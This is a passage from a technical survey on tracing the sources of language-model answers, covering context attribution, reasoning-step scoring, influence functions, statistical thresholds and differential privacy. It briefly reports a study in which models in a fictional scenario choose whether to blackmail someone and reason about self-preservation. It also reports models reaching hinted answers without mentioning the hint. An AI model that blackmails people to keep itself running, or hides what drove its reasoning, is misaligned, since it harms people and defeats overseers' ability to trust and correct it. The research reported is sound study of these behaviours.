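Tests with conflicting documents show how often that inference would fail. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted their own answers. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the contradiction. In the rest, the model most often followed the document without comment, a pattern called silent adoption. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) similarly found, in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, that earlier question-answering models in their best-performing settings relied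 mostly on retrieved passages, and that contradictions between sources hardly changed the models' confidence.

Confident answers can be expected to resist a contrary document more because they start with higher odds. Suppose the document divides the odds of the model's original answer by 20. An answer with a probability of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to about 5 to 1, or a probability of 0.83. An answer with a probability of 0.80 falls to 0.17. Confidence would predict resistance perfectly if every document had the same effect on the odds, but that effect depends on the model, the document and the task.

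*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds that certainty is the main predictor in only one of three kinds of experiment. In the others, the main predictors are how coherent the evidence is and whether the task calls for the model's own knowledge. Changing only the task's framing reduced the share of answers that followed the context from nearly 100 per cent to between 6 and 71 per cent. When the task called for the model's own knowledge, the context changed an answer less often if the model was more certain of it.

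The weak correlation between familiarity and susceptibility in Du and colleagues' study also suggests that the relationship is modest, and some of Kim and colleagues' models showed no resistance even for well-learned facts. Some developers still build on it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a method that asks a model to decide how much to trust its context based on its confidence in its own answer. If the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, this method could lead it to reject a correct document.

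## Studies of answers that combine or infer facts

Closed-book tests and context-ablation scores are easiest to interpret when one source states the answer. If a model calculates its answer or combines two facts, there may be no such source. A score then has to measure how much the answer depends on text that doesn't state it.

### A birth year and an age

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example that ContextCite can get wrong. The context mentions a person born in 1990, and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite would probably trace the first sentence to the right part of the context, but it might find no source for the second, although the age follows from the birth year.

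This happens because ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the answer unchanged in every run. When ContextCite deletes the birth year from the context, the model can still read the year in the first sentence of its answer. The table gives invented probabilities for this case. In the last row, the model writes a new first sentence after the deletion, and a wrong birth year never leads to an age of 34.

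| Statement | With the birth year in the context | Without it | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1990" | 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.86 |
| "He is 34 years old", first sentence held fixed | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| "He is 34 years old", first sentence regenerated | 0.91 | 0.02 | 3.87 |

Holding the first sentence fixed measures the direct effect of the context on the age. Regenerating it measures the total effect, which includes the path through the first sentence. An auditor needs the total effect to know whether correcting the page would correct the age. In this example, the total effect is the sum of the other two scores, so the credit is lost only if the user scores the age by itself instead of the whole answer.

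Regenerating answers takes more computation than scoring a fixed text. One run gives the probability of a fixed text, but the experimenter has to sample many answers to estimate the probability that the model gives a particular age when its first sentence can vary. Sampling 100 new answers for each of ContextCite's 32 shortened contexts would require 3,200 answers. The experimenter also needs a rule for answers that give no age, since a model may answer "I don't know" when the birth year is missing from its context.

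### Following the chain of statements

Scoring each link in the chain and then combining the scores takes less computation. CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, divides the credit for each generated sentence among all earlier text, including the model's own sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the age gets 0.8 of its credit from the first sentence, 0.1 from the context and 0.1 from the question. If the first sentence gets 0.9 of its credit from the context and 0.1 from the question, the context's share of the credit for the age is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

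Passing credit along in this way made several attribution methods more faithful, with average gains of up to 40 per cent. But CAGE's shares for the context and the question always add up to 1, so the model's weights would get no credit even if the model had recalled the birth year from training.

*Tokengeist* gives an example in which a customer-service model that uses tools tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The model had inferred this in an earlier turn from the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance field in the booking record. A single round of attribution scored the message confirming the cancellation highest, although that message doesn't mention insurance. Tracing the model's own turns back to earlier ones led to the customer's stated reason.

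Across four models, this recursive tracing raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 per cent to 82–94 per cent. Language models produced the answer key, which lists the turns that supplied the information, and people checked part of it. In one of the benchmark's two parts, a different model had written the conversations. The result is therefore better evidence that the method finds where information came from than that it measures a source's effect on the answer.

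*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up influence over all paths between tokens in models that read both images and text. A token's score counts the paths that start at it or pass through it. The birth year in the context and the model's own first sentence would both get credit for the same path, so these scores can rank the links but do not divide the credit among them.

### Scoring written reasoning steps

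Models built to reason may write more than a hundred sentences before they answer, and each can affect the result. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, scored the sentences in 20 solutions to ten difficult maths problems. The solutions came from a model with 14 billion weights and averaged 144 sentences. Two of the scores measure a sentence's effect on the final answer:

- Forced-answer importance compares the answers the model gives when the experimenter stops it just before the sentence and just after it.
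- Counterfactual importance compares the final answers when the model continues from the sentence with those when it writes a sentence with a different meaning instead and continues from there.

Each comparison takes 100 samples per condition and measures the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, while plans and changes of direction had the highest counterfactual importance. Suppose a model decides to work out a man's age from his birth year and then writes "2024 − 1990 = 34". Making it answer just before the subtraction may change the answer. But if it can continue, it will nearly always do the subtraction eventually, so the sentence containing the subtraction has little counterfactual importance.

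Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time to measure its direct effect on each later sentence. These effects had an average correlation of 0.20 with the effects they found by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the two measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Still, with correlations this low, an auditor's choice of method can change which step looks responsible.

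A step that an experimenter removes may also reappear later in the reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample until a sentence's content stays out of the rest of the text, then measure the effect on the answer. This is like masking every copy of a fact in a document, except that the model keeps writing new copies.

They applied the method to four models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed the decision (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The simpler score, which ignores later repetition, made all kinds of sentence look about equally important. A reason the model writes in its reasoning may therefore have little effect on its decision.

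Part of the context can also influence the answer through the model's reasoning without any sentence mentioning it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each, one chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied more and more of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so no single sentence carried the hint in the way that "He was born in 1990" carries the birth year. The size of the rise is harder to interpret because they selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and reasoning that reached the same answer without a hint might have had a similar effect.

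Mistaken steps can also help a model reach the solution. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses gradients to score parts of the reasoning, and notes that tokens with negative scores may belong to such steps. It therefore reports the strength of a segment's influence separately from how consistently its tokens push in one direction. CAGE would set these negative scores to zero.

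### Combining two facts without written steps

If a model combines facts internally, it writes no intermediate sentence to score. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tested 41 models on questions that require combining facts. One question was which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" by combining her birth year, 1984, with the host of the 1984 Games, or because many documents mention her and the country together.

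To rule out this shortcut, Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents. This left 7,232 questions. They counted a question only if the model knew both facts separately, and excluded it if the model also gave the correct answer when the subject was missing. They also excluded cases where the model wrote out the intermediate fact. The two best models had these success rates:

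| Fact linking the two parts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o's success rate was 92.8 per cent when it could write out the steps. A year links the facts in 96 per cent of the questions and a country in only 166 questions, so the overall figures mostly reflect results on the year questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about countries together. These models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

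When a model succeeds on such a question, it probably needed both facts, as in the joint-need case. Leaving the evidence for either fact out of training would then remove most of the answer's probability, so each fact should have a high leave-one-out score. If the model used a shortcut, neither fact may have mattered. On a similar set of questions without these precautions, the measured success rate was about three times as high. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model combined two facts just because it knows both and answers the combined question correctly.

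The evidence is stronger for OLMo 7B, because its training data is public and the researchers could check every sequence it was trained on. Among 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some point in training, it answered 13 correctly at some point. In 12 of these cases, it could answer the combined question only after it had learned the separate facts.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that the models learned separately. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and combined them well when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The loss on the correct answers was also about the same as on random ones, so a graded score would not have revealed partial success.

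A training document's score can therefore depend on how the model answers. Leaving either fact out of training would probably make these models fail if they wrote out the steps, but it would change almost nothing if they had to answer at once, because their accuracy was already at chance level.

### Training documents that teach a procedure

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to look for the documents that supply the facts and methods a model uses in its answers. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations, and the scores measured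 influence on the whole written solution.

| Questions whose answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The sample did contain some answers to the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents outside the top 500 that contained the result of a step. The highest-ranked documents more often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or a formula for finding a slope.

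A document's influence on one reasoning question tended to predict its influence on another that required the same procedure with different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions, and absent for most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Similar wording therefore does not explain the correlation, although the formatting of the steps explains some of it.

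Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures from many documents instead of retrieving solutions. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which fits this conclusion less well but may be noise. The sample could also have missed rare documents with a large influence on reasoning, but Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were clearly relevant.

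If they are right, a page that explains slopes has a similar, small score for every slope question. Such scores could help a developer choose training data, but they would not identify a page to correct when one answer is wrong.

### Whether "inferred" can be a matter of degree

A useful measure of inference has to test how the answer depends on its premises. If every answer without a high-scoring source counted as "inferred", the category would include both the 34-year-old's age and a guess based on a person's name. It would also include a fact with six copies in the context, where each copy scores low because the others can replace it.

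Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, measure this dependence between reasoning steps. Suppose one step calculates 3x, the next calculates 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. Either value narrows the range of possible answers, but only the two together determine it, so the steps provide synergistic information. A step that repeats an earlier calculation provides only redundant information. Their index for a step is:

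redundant information − η × the larger of the step's unique and synergistic information

Here η is a constant of at least 1, and a positive result marks the step as repetitive. On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, the index was right 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for a measure of similarity in meaning.

A single solution doesn't provide the distribution that the decomposition needs, so Halder and colleagues have a language model generate up to 50 versions of each problem and solution with different numbers. They convert the text into numerical representations and sort these into ten clusters. The earlier steps, the current step and the answer can form 1,000 combinations of clusters, so 50 versions leave most combinations empty and the estimates are likely to be noisy. The method never uses the probabilities of the model that wrote the original solution, so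 its synergy describes how the steps of such a problem relate to the answer, not whether that model needed both the earlier steps and the current one.

An experimenter can test the model itself by changing a premise. In the example of the bridge's fiftieth anniversary, changing the opening year on the page from 1931 to 1932 should change the answer from 1981 to 1982, a year that appears nowhere on the page. The model has to write its whole answer again each time, because an intermediate sentence kept from the old answer could still contain the original year. If 90 of 100 such changes produce the correct new anniversary, the graded score is 0.90.

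This score measures how reliably the model applies the calculation, not what fraction of the original answer it inferred. The test also works only for premises in the context, because swapping an opening year that the model knows from training would require changing its weights. A closed-book test can't help in that case, because a model that calculates 1981 and one that memorised the anniversary give the same answer.

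## Statistical error and thresholds for audit decisions

If a model gives the correct new anniversary in 90 of 100 tests that change the opening year, its score is 0.90, but another 100 tests might give 0.86 or 0.94. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. Here it runs from 0.83 to 0.94. An auditor who requires a score of at least 0.85 can't tell from these tests whether the model passes.

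### Random error and bias

What varies by chance depends on the score:

| Score | What varies from one measurement to the next |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | Which sentences each run deletes |
| Leave-one-out on a fixed answer | Almost nothing, until the auditor changes the question's wording or samples another answer |
| Scores from regenerated answers | The sampled answers |
| Counterfactual memorisation and influence | The documents in each subset, the starting weights and the order of the data |
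| Influence estimates | The starting weights and data order behind the finished model, and any random projection of its gradients |
| Extraction tests | The sampled continuations, unless the experimenter calculates their probability directly |
| Closed-book tests | The sampled answers and the wording of the question |

Repeated measurements reduce error most when they resample the largest source of variation. Suppose a model answers a closed-book question correctly half the time on average, but this rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 across wordings. With five wordings and 100 answers to each, the standard error (how much the estimate would typically vary between experiments) is 0.092. Collecting 1,000 answers to each wording lowers it only to 0.090. Using 50 wordings with ten answers each lowers it to 0.035, while keeping the total at 500 answers.

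Bias is an error that remains however often the experimenter repeats the measurement. If a context contains an undetected copy of a fact, deleting the known copy gives the same low score every time. Choices such as the removal method also cause differences that more runs cannot eliminate. Zhang and colleagues recalculated their memorisation scores from the logit of each model's accuracy instead of the accuracy itself. The two versions of the scores had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 on the three datasets. Both versions used the same 400 models, so their disagreement comes from the scale, and training more models would not remove it.

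### The standard error of a memorisation score

In Zhang and colleagues' retraining design, about 100 of the 400 models trained on a given document and about 300 did not. If accuracy on that document has a standard deviation of s within each group, the standard error of the score is:

standard error = s × √(1/100 + 1/300)

If s is assumed to be 0.05, the standard error is 0.0058, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 0.011 either side of the score. A score from a single pair of models would have a standard error of 0.071. Because the subsets are random, the number of models that trained on a document usually lies between 83 and 117, but this variation changes the standard error by less than 0.0005. Halving the standard error would take 1,600 models. An auditor with the models' results should calculate s for each document instead of assuming a value.

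This error applies to an average over models, and the document's effect on the deployed model remains uncertain even if that average is precise. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that treating the deployed model as fixed does not remove this uncertainty, because retraining without the document could produce many different models.

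### Screening many documents

Testing two million documents at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 100,000 false alarms if none of them had any effect. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent, the Bonferroni correction divides that 5 per cent among the tests, giving each document a false-alarm probability of 0.05/2,000,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. On a normal distribution, the threshold is then about 5.5 standard errors above zero, or a score of about 0.03.

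The cut-off rises slowly as the number of tests grows. Comparing the two million documents with 10,000 new texts makes 20 billion pairs, which requires a cut-off of 6.9 standard errors, or 0.04. These figures rely on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable for groups of 100 and 300 models.

A score above 0.03 can still be unimportant. The notice of new share options in RealNews scored 0.036, which would pass this screen, but that was among the lowest scores that Zhang and colleagues printed. Nearly every article in that dataset has some effect on its own prediction, so a test against zero is more useful for influence on other texts. With the assumed standard deviation, chance would give about 500 of the two million training articles an apparent influence above 0.02 on any one new article. This is consistent with the paper, which reports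 no visible relation between articles below that level.

An auditor who can tolerate some false alarms can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits their expected share among the flagged items. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, where q is the chosen limit, and flags the first k items. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applied it to 30 combinations of attribution method and benchmark, each compared with a baseline that uses only position. Eight combinations beat the baseline with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and six remained significant after the correction at q = 0.05.

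When a test compares a score with random alternatives, the number of alternatives limits how small the p-value can be. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of removing one direction from a model's internal states with the effects of removing 500 random directions. Even if the chosen direction beats all 500, the p-value cannot fall below 1/501, or about 0.002. That was low enough for the paper's eight main tests, but meeting the Bonferroni cut-off for two million documents would take 40 million random comparisons. The same limit applies to testing extraction against matched control passages. An auditor who tests 100 passages with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 1,999 controls for any result to be significant.

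Scores that pass screening are also too high on average, because a document is more likely to pass if chance has raised its score. The auditor should re-estimate those documents' effects with models that were not used in the screening.

### Noise in training-data attribution

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the effect of one training example can be distinguished from the randomness of training. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, then retrained them without each image in turn. For each comparison, they used ten training runs and the last five saved versions from each run. They tested whether the change in loss on a test image differed from zero. They then averaged the p-values over 135,000 pairs of training and test images for the digits and 250,000 for the photographs.

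| What differed between training runs | Average p-value, digits | Average p-value, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the data only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

The starting weights therefore added more noise than the order of the data. Larger models were noisier too. With the starting weights fixed, the average p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when the researchers added a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger type of network.

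The comparisons between settings are more informative than the p-values. If no image had any effect and the test's assumptions held, the p-values would average 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the assumptions did not hold exactly. The networks and datasets were also tiny compared with those of language models. A single document among millions will usually have a smaller effect than one image among 150, and a smaller effect is harder to detect.

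A stable estimate can still be wrong. For the digits, one method that compares only the directions of two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the effects of actual retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call such estimates overconfident. In the digit experiment they examine most closely, no estimator's average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining. The researchers advise using attribution only for pairs whose effect is large compared with the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments.

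The average can also miss an effect. For example, if every model trained without a document gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, and training with the document moves half the models to 0.1 and half to 0.9, the average stays at 0.5. The document's score is then zero, even though the document determines how far the developer can trust any one model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a document changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They find examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing the mean. They also use this approach to derive influence functions without assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

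### Intervals for ContextCite scores

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate random error without new measurements. For ContextCite, the software would draw 32 runs with replacement from the original 32, refit the formula, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The range covering the middle 95 per cent of a sentence's weights would be its confidence interval.

LASSO makes this interval misleading because its penalty pulls the estimated weight towards zero in every refit. Suppose a sentence's true weight is 5, the penalty lowers the estimate by 1 on average, and the standard error is 0.4. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate then contains the true weight only about 29 per cent of the time. With four times as many runs and the same penalty, the standard error falls to 0.2, so the interval narrows around the wrong value and contains the true weight only about 0.1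 per cent of the time. A sentence with a weight of zero in nearly every refit gets an interval of zero width, even if it has an effect too small to detect with 32 runs.

One remedy is to select sentences with LASSO and then estimate their weights by ordinary regression on new runs. ContextCite keeps or deletes each sentence independently of the others, so leaving the unselected sentences out of this regression adds noise but no bias. For a single sentence, the auditor can compare the average logit in new runs with and without it. If the logit has a standard deviation of 2 within each group, the standard error is 0.71 with 32 runs in total and 0.25 with 256, the most Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried in their main experiment.

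Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared LASSO with ordinary regression on held-out ablations, and found that LASSO needed fewer runs to predict the model's behaviour accurately. This kind of check tests the formula as a whole, not the weight of any single sentence, and its result can be imprecise. With ten held-out runs, the rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

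Liaw and colleagues note that gradient-based methods and surrogate formulas such as ContextCite's have no formal accuracy guarantee for modern models. Their own method's guarantee holds for all sources at once with 99 per cent probability, so an auditor would not need to correct further for the number of sentences. But it bounds the error only up to an unspecified constant, so it does not give a numerical interval for a particular answer.

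### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from cases with known answers, without assuming a normal distribution. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) uses it to find passages that support or contradict a claim. Suppose an auditor has 99 calibration claims, each with at least one passage that annotators marked as support. The software scores the passages and ranks the claims by the score of their best supporting passage, from highest to lowest. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the threshold is the score of the 90th claim. For a new claim, the software returns every passage that scores at least as high.

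The guarantee requires the new claim to be exchangeable with the calibration claims, meaning that it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The search must also have found a supporting passage. The claim's best supporting passage then has at least a 90 per cent chance of meeting the threshold. This holds even if the scoring model is poor, but a poor model makes the sets larger.

Jenkins and Cardei calibrated the method on 2,000 claims from VitaminC, where different versions of a Wikipedia paragraph support and contradict the same claim. With a target of 90 per cent, the sets contained a supporting passage for 92.1 per cent of the test claims that had one, and a contradicting passage for 92.9 per cent. The support sets averaged 3.26 passages, fewer than half of which actually supported the claim, and the sets contained every supporting passage for only 45.7 per cent of claims.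 A stricter calibration raised this to 91.6 per cent, but the sets then averaged 8.31 passages. An auditor who has to correct every copy of an error would need the stricter version.

The guarantee failed when the test claims were less like the calibration claims. On FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, the sets contained a contradicting passage for only 67.3 per cent of claims, against a target of 80. Jenkins and Cardei had calibrated on other FEVER claims, and they attribute the shortfall partly to differences between groups of Wikipedia pages. Using the FEVER threshold on VitaminC gave 77.9 per cent support coverage, against a target of 90. They conclude that every deployment needs its own labelled calibration cases.

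These sets identify sources that support an answer, whether or not those sources caused it. To apply the same procedure to causes, an auditor would need calibration answers whose causes are known, such as instructions planted in the context, as in the tests of ContextCite. The guarantee would then hold for other answers with planted causes, but might not extend to ordinary answers.

The error rate that a conformal threshold controls is also easy to misread. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) sets a threshold on retrieval scores and describes it as guaranteeing that a passage above it comes from the right source. But if the calibration cases are all passages from the right source, the threshold controls only the share of such passages that score above it. The share of passages above the threshold that come from the right source can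 be much lower.

### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 answers for dependence on an outdated policy page, and 5 per cent of them, or 500, do depend on it. The test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it flags 450 of these and misses 50. Its specificity is also 90 per cent, so it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,500 answers, or 950. Of the 1,400 flags, 450 are correct, or 32 per cent. If 20 per cent of the answers depended on the page, 69 per cent of the same test's flags would be correct.

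A stricter cut-off produces fewer false flags but misses more answers that should be flagged. In the table, the stricter cut-off has an assumed sensitivity of 60 per cent and specificity of 99 per cent. Each false flag costs £50 because someone withdraws a sound answer.

| | Original cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic answers missed | 50 | 200 |
| Sound answers flagged | 950 | 95 |
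| Total cost if each miss costs £200 | £57,500 | £44,750 |
| Total cost if each miss costs £1,000 | £97,500 | £204,750 |

The stricter cut-off is cheaper as long as a miss costs less than £285. For a single answer with a known probability p of being problematic, flagging is worthwhile when:

p > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

With costs of £50 and £200, the auditor should flag an answer if p is above 20 per cent. This threshold depends on the consequences of each error, so a statistical convention such as the 5 per cent level cannot supply it.

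A raw score isn't a probability, so the auditor has to learn what it implies from cases with known sources. The same applies to a model's own reports of what influenced its answers, which *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) checked by asking each question again without the passage. Before the model was trained to report influence, it credited the passage in 98 per cent of the cases where the passage had influenced the answer, but also in 65 per cent of those where it had not. At these rates, if the passage had influenced 500 of 10,000 answers, the model would credit it correctly 490 times and wrongly about 6,200 times. After training, the rates were 86 to 92 per cent and 21 to 38 per cent, which would still produce 2,000 to 3,600 false credits.

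The number of calibration cases limits how precisely the auditor can estimate these rates. If a test correctly clears 45 of 50 sound answers, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent. Among 9,500 sound answers, it would then falsely flag between about 400 and 2,000. On another dataset in *Did the Model Use That?*, misinformation influenced only five to eight answers, too few for the paper to report balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity).

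The calibration cases should also resemble the audited answers in length, topic and type of source, because ContextCite scores from different answers are not comparable. Calibration can't help when the score carries no information about the source, as in the near-chance results on WMDP-Cyber++. About 5 per cent of the flagged answers would then be problematic wherever the auditor set the cut-off, the same share as in the whole collection.

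### When to return "undetermined"

An auditor can flag an answer, clear it, or mark it "undetermined" and check further. Suppose a further check costs £10 and settles whether the answer should be flagged, while a false flag costs £50 and a miss £200. If p is the probability that the answer should be flagged, clearing it has an expected cost of £200 × p, and flagging it has an expected cost of £50 × (1 − p). The check is cheaper than both when p is between 5 and 80 per cent, so "undetermined" is the right result in that range.

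In the example of 10,000 answers, an answer flagged by the original test has a 32 per cent probability of being a true positive, and an unflagged answer has a 0.6 per cent probability of being a miss. The auditor should therefore clear the unflagged answers and check the 1,400 flagged ones. The checks cost £14,000 and the 50 misses cost £10,000, for a total of £24,000. Acting on every flag without checking would cost £57,500.

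Returning "undetermined" whenever a score is close to the cut-off works only if scores further away are more reliable. Jenkins and Cardei tested this by having their system abstain unless the evidence on one side was stronger by a certain margin. With their usual scoring model, a larger margin raised accuracy on the remaining claims from 90.1 to 92.9 per cent. With a weaker model, accuracy fell from 51.6 to 36.3 per cent because that model's most confident verdicts were often wrong. In a small trial with live retrieval, the system abstained on none of the 142 claims for which the search found no evidence either way.

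An auditor therefore needs grounds for "undetermined" besides a score near the cut-off. The error rates may not apply if the answer is unlike the calibration cases, and the test may have a bias it cannot detect, such as one caused by an unmasked copy of the evidence. If the confidence interval includes the cut-off, more runs may settle the question. A suspected copy calls for a search of the context, and an unfamiliar type of answer calls for new calibration cases.

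## What a graded source profile can certify to an auditor

A graded source profile gives several provenance scores for one answer instead of a single source label. Each score supports only some statements about the answer, so an auditor who signs a profile has to know which statements its scores support.

### Three answers and their profiles

Suppose an auditor examines three correct answers from the same model. The first is "Paris", which the model gives with a retrieved page in its context that names Paris as the capital of France. The second is a museum's new entry fee, which was set after the model's training ended and appears only on the retrieved page. The third is the year a village mill burned down, which the model gives without any context and which only one training document mentions.

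| | Capital of France | Entry fee | Mill fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the page | 0.99 | 0.95 | No page |
| Closed-book probability | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Whole-context score (fall in log-probability) | 0.02 | 3.86 | No context to remove |
| Counterfactual memorisation of a training document that states the fact | 0.00 | No such document | 0.45 |
| Chance of reproducing 50 tokens of that document in one attempt | 0.30 | No such document | Below 0.001 |

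| | The auditor can state | The auditor cannot state |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | The model would very probably have answered "Paris" without the page. | The model did not use the page. |
| Entry fee | Without the page, the model would rarely have given this fee. | The page supports this fee. |
| Mill fire | Training on the document makes models of this kind much better at predicting its text. | No prompt can make this model reproduce the document. |

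The model did not need the page about France, but it may still have copied the answer from that page. The profile for the entry fee would look the same if the model had misread the page, so the auditor still has to read the page. The memorisation score for the mill fire concerns the document's wording, so the auditor would need the document's counterfactual influence on the answer to connect the document to the year. None of the profiles includes the interaction between the page and the weights, because calculating it requires four probabilities and only two can be measured on a finished model.

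### The access each score requires

What an outside auditor can measure in 2026 depends largely on what the developer has released:

| Score | What it needs | Hosted model that returns only text | Published weights | Published weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | Repeated answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Context ablation | Token probabilities, or many new answers | With new answers | Yes | Yes |
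| Extraction | The text to test, with token probabilities or repeated attempts | With repeated attempts | Yes | Yes |
| Probes of internal states | Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Influence estimates | Weights and training data | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual memorisation | Training data, the training procedure and many retrained models | No | No | Only with enough computing power |

For an extraction test, the auditor also needs to know whether the text was in the training data, which is public for only a few models, such as OLMo 2. For most other models with published weights, an outside auditor can complete only the first four rows.

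### Measurements and guarantees

All these scores describe tests that someone has run. If 1,000 prompts fail to extract a document, another may succeed. A guarantee has to cover every prompt, and differential privacy provides one by limiting how much any single document can affect training. A training procedure has this property if, for any two datasets that differ in one document and any set of outputs,

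P(output in the set, trained with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(output in the set, trained without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. The output can be the model itself or anything it later writes. In the strictest version, δ is zero. If ε is 1, the document can then raise the chance of any output by a factor of at most e, or 2.72. If models trained without a document would print a certain phone number once in a million attempts, models trained with it would do so at most 2.72 times in a million.

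The inequality also limits counterfactual memorisation. When δ is zero, the score cannot exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 when ε is 1. The report on job discrimination that scored 0.65 in RealNews could not have scored above 0.46 if the models had been trained with these settings. The inequality also makes rare facts hard to learn. If models that never saw the document about the mill guessed the year 1 per cent of the time, models trained on it could give the year at most 2.7 per cent of the time on average, far below the 60 per cent in the profile.

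Copies weaken the guarantee because each one multiplies the allowed factor by e^ε. With ε at 1, two copies allow a factor of 7.4 and ten allow about 22,000. The bound is useless for a fact that thousands of documents state, such as the capital of France. Like counterfactual memorisation, the guarantee describes a training procedure, not one deployed model.

Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, is a real example. During training, its developers limited the size of each example's gradient and added random noise. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), this training satisfies the inequality with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long document consists of several units. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repetition counts as a separate unit. One sequence can therefore raise the chance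 of an output by a factor of about 7.4, but seven copies could raise it by a factor of 1.2 million.

With these settings, the guarantee alone would allow a counterfactual memorisation of up to 0.76 for a single sequence. The developers' extraction test was much more reassuring. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about 1 million samples of training text. It never continued with the next 50 tokens, even when they allowed differences of up to 10 per cent, whereas every earlier Gemma model did so at a detectable rate. The test would reveal some memorised text that appears many times in the training data, where the guarantee is weak, but only the guarantee covers prompts that nobody tried.

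The protection appears to reduce factual knowledge. VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 39.8 per cent for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0 per cent for the much older GPT-2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the same three models by FactScore, the share of statements in a text that a reference source supports. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 per cent, Gemma 3 50.4 and GPT-2 39.1. Some of the gap between the two Gemma models may have other causes, since VaultGemma uses the older training recipe of Gemma 2.

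### A guarantee for copyrighted works

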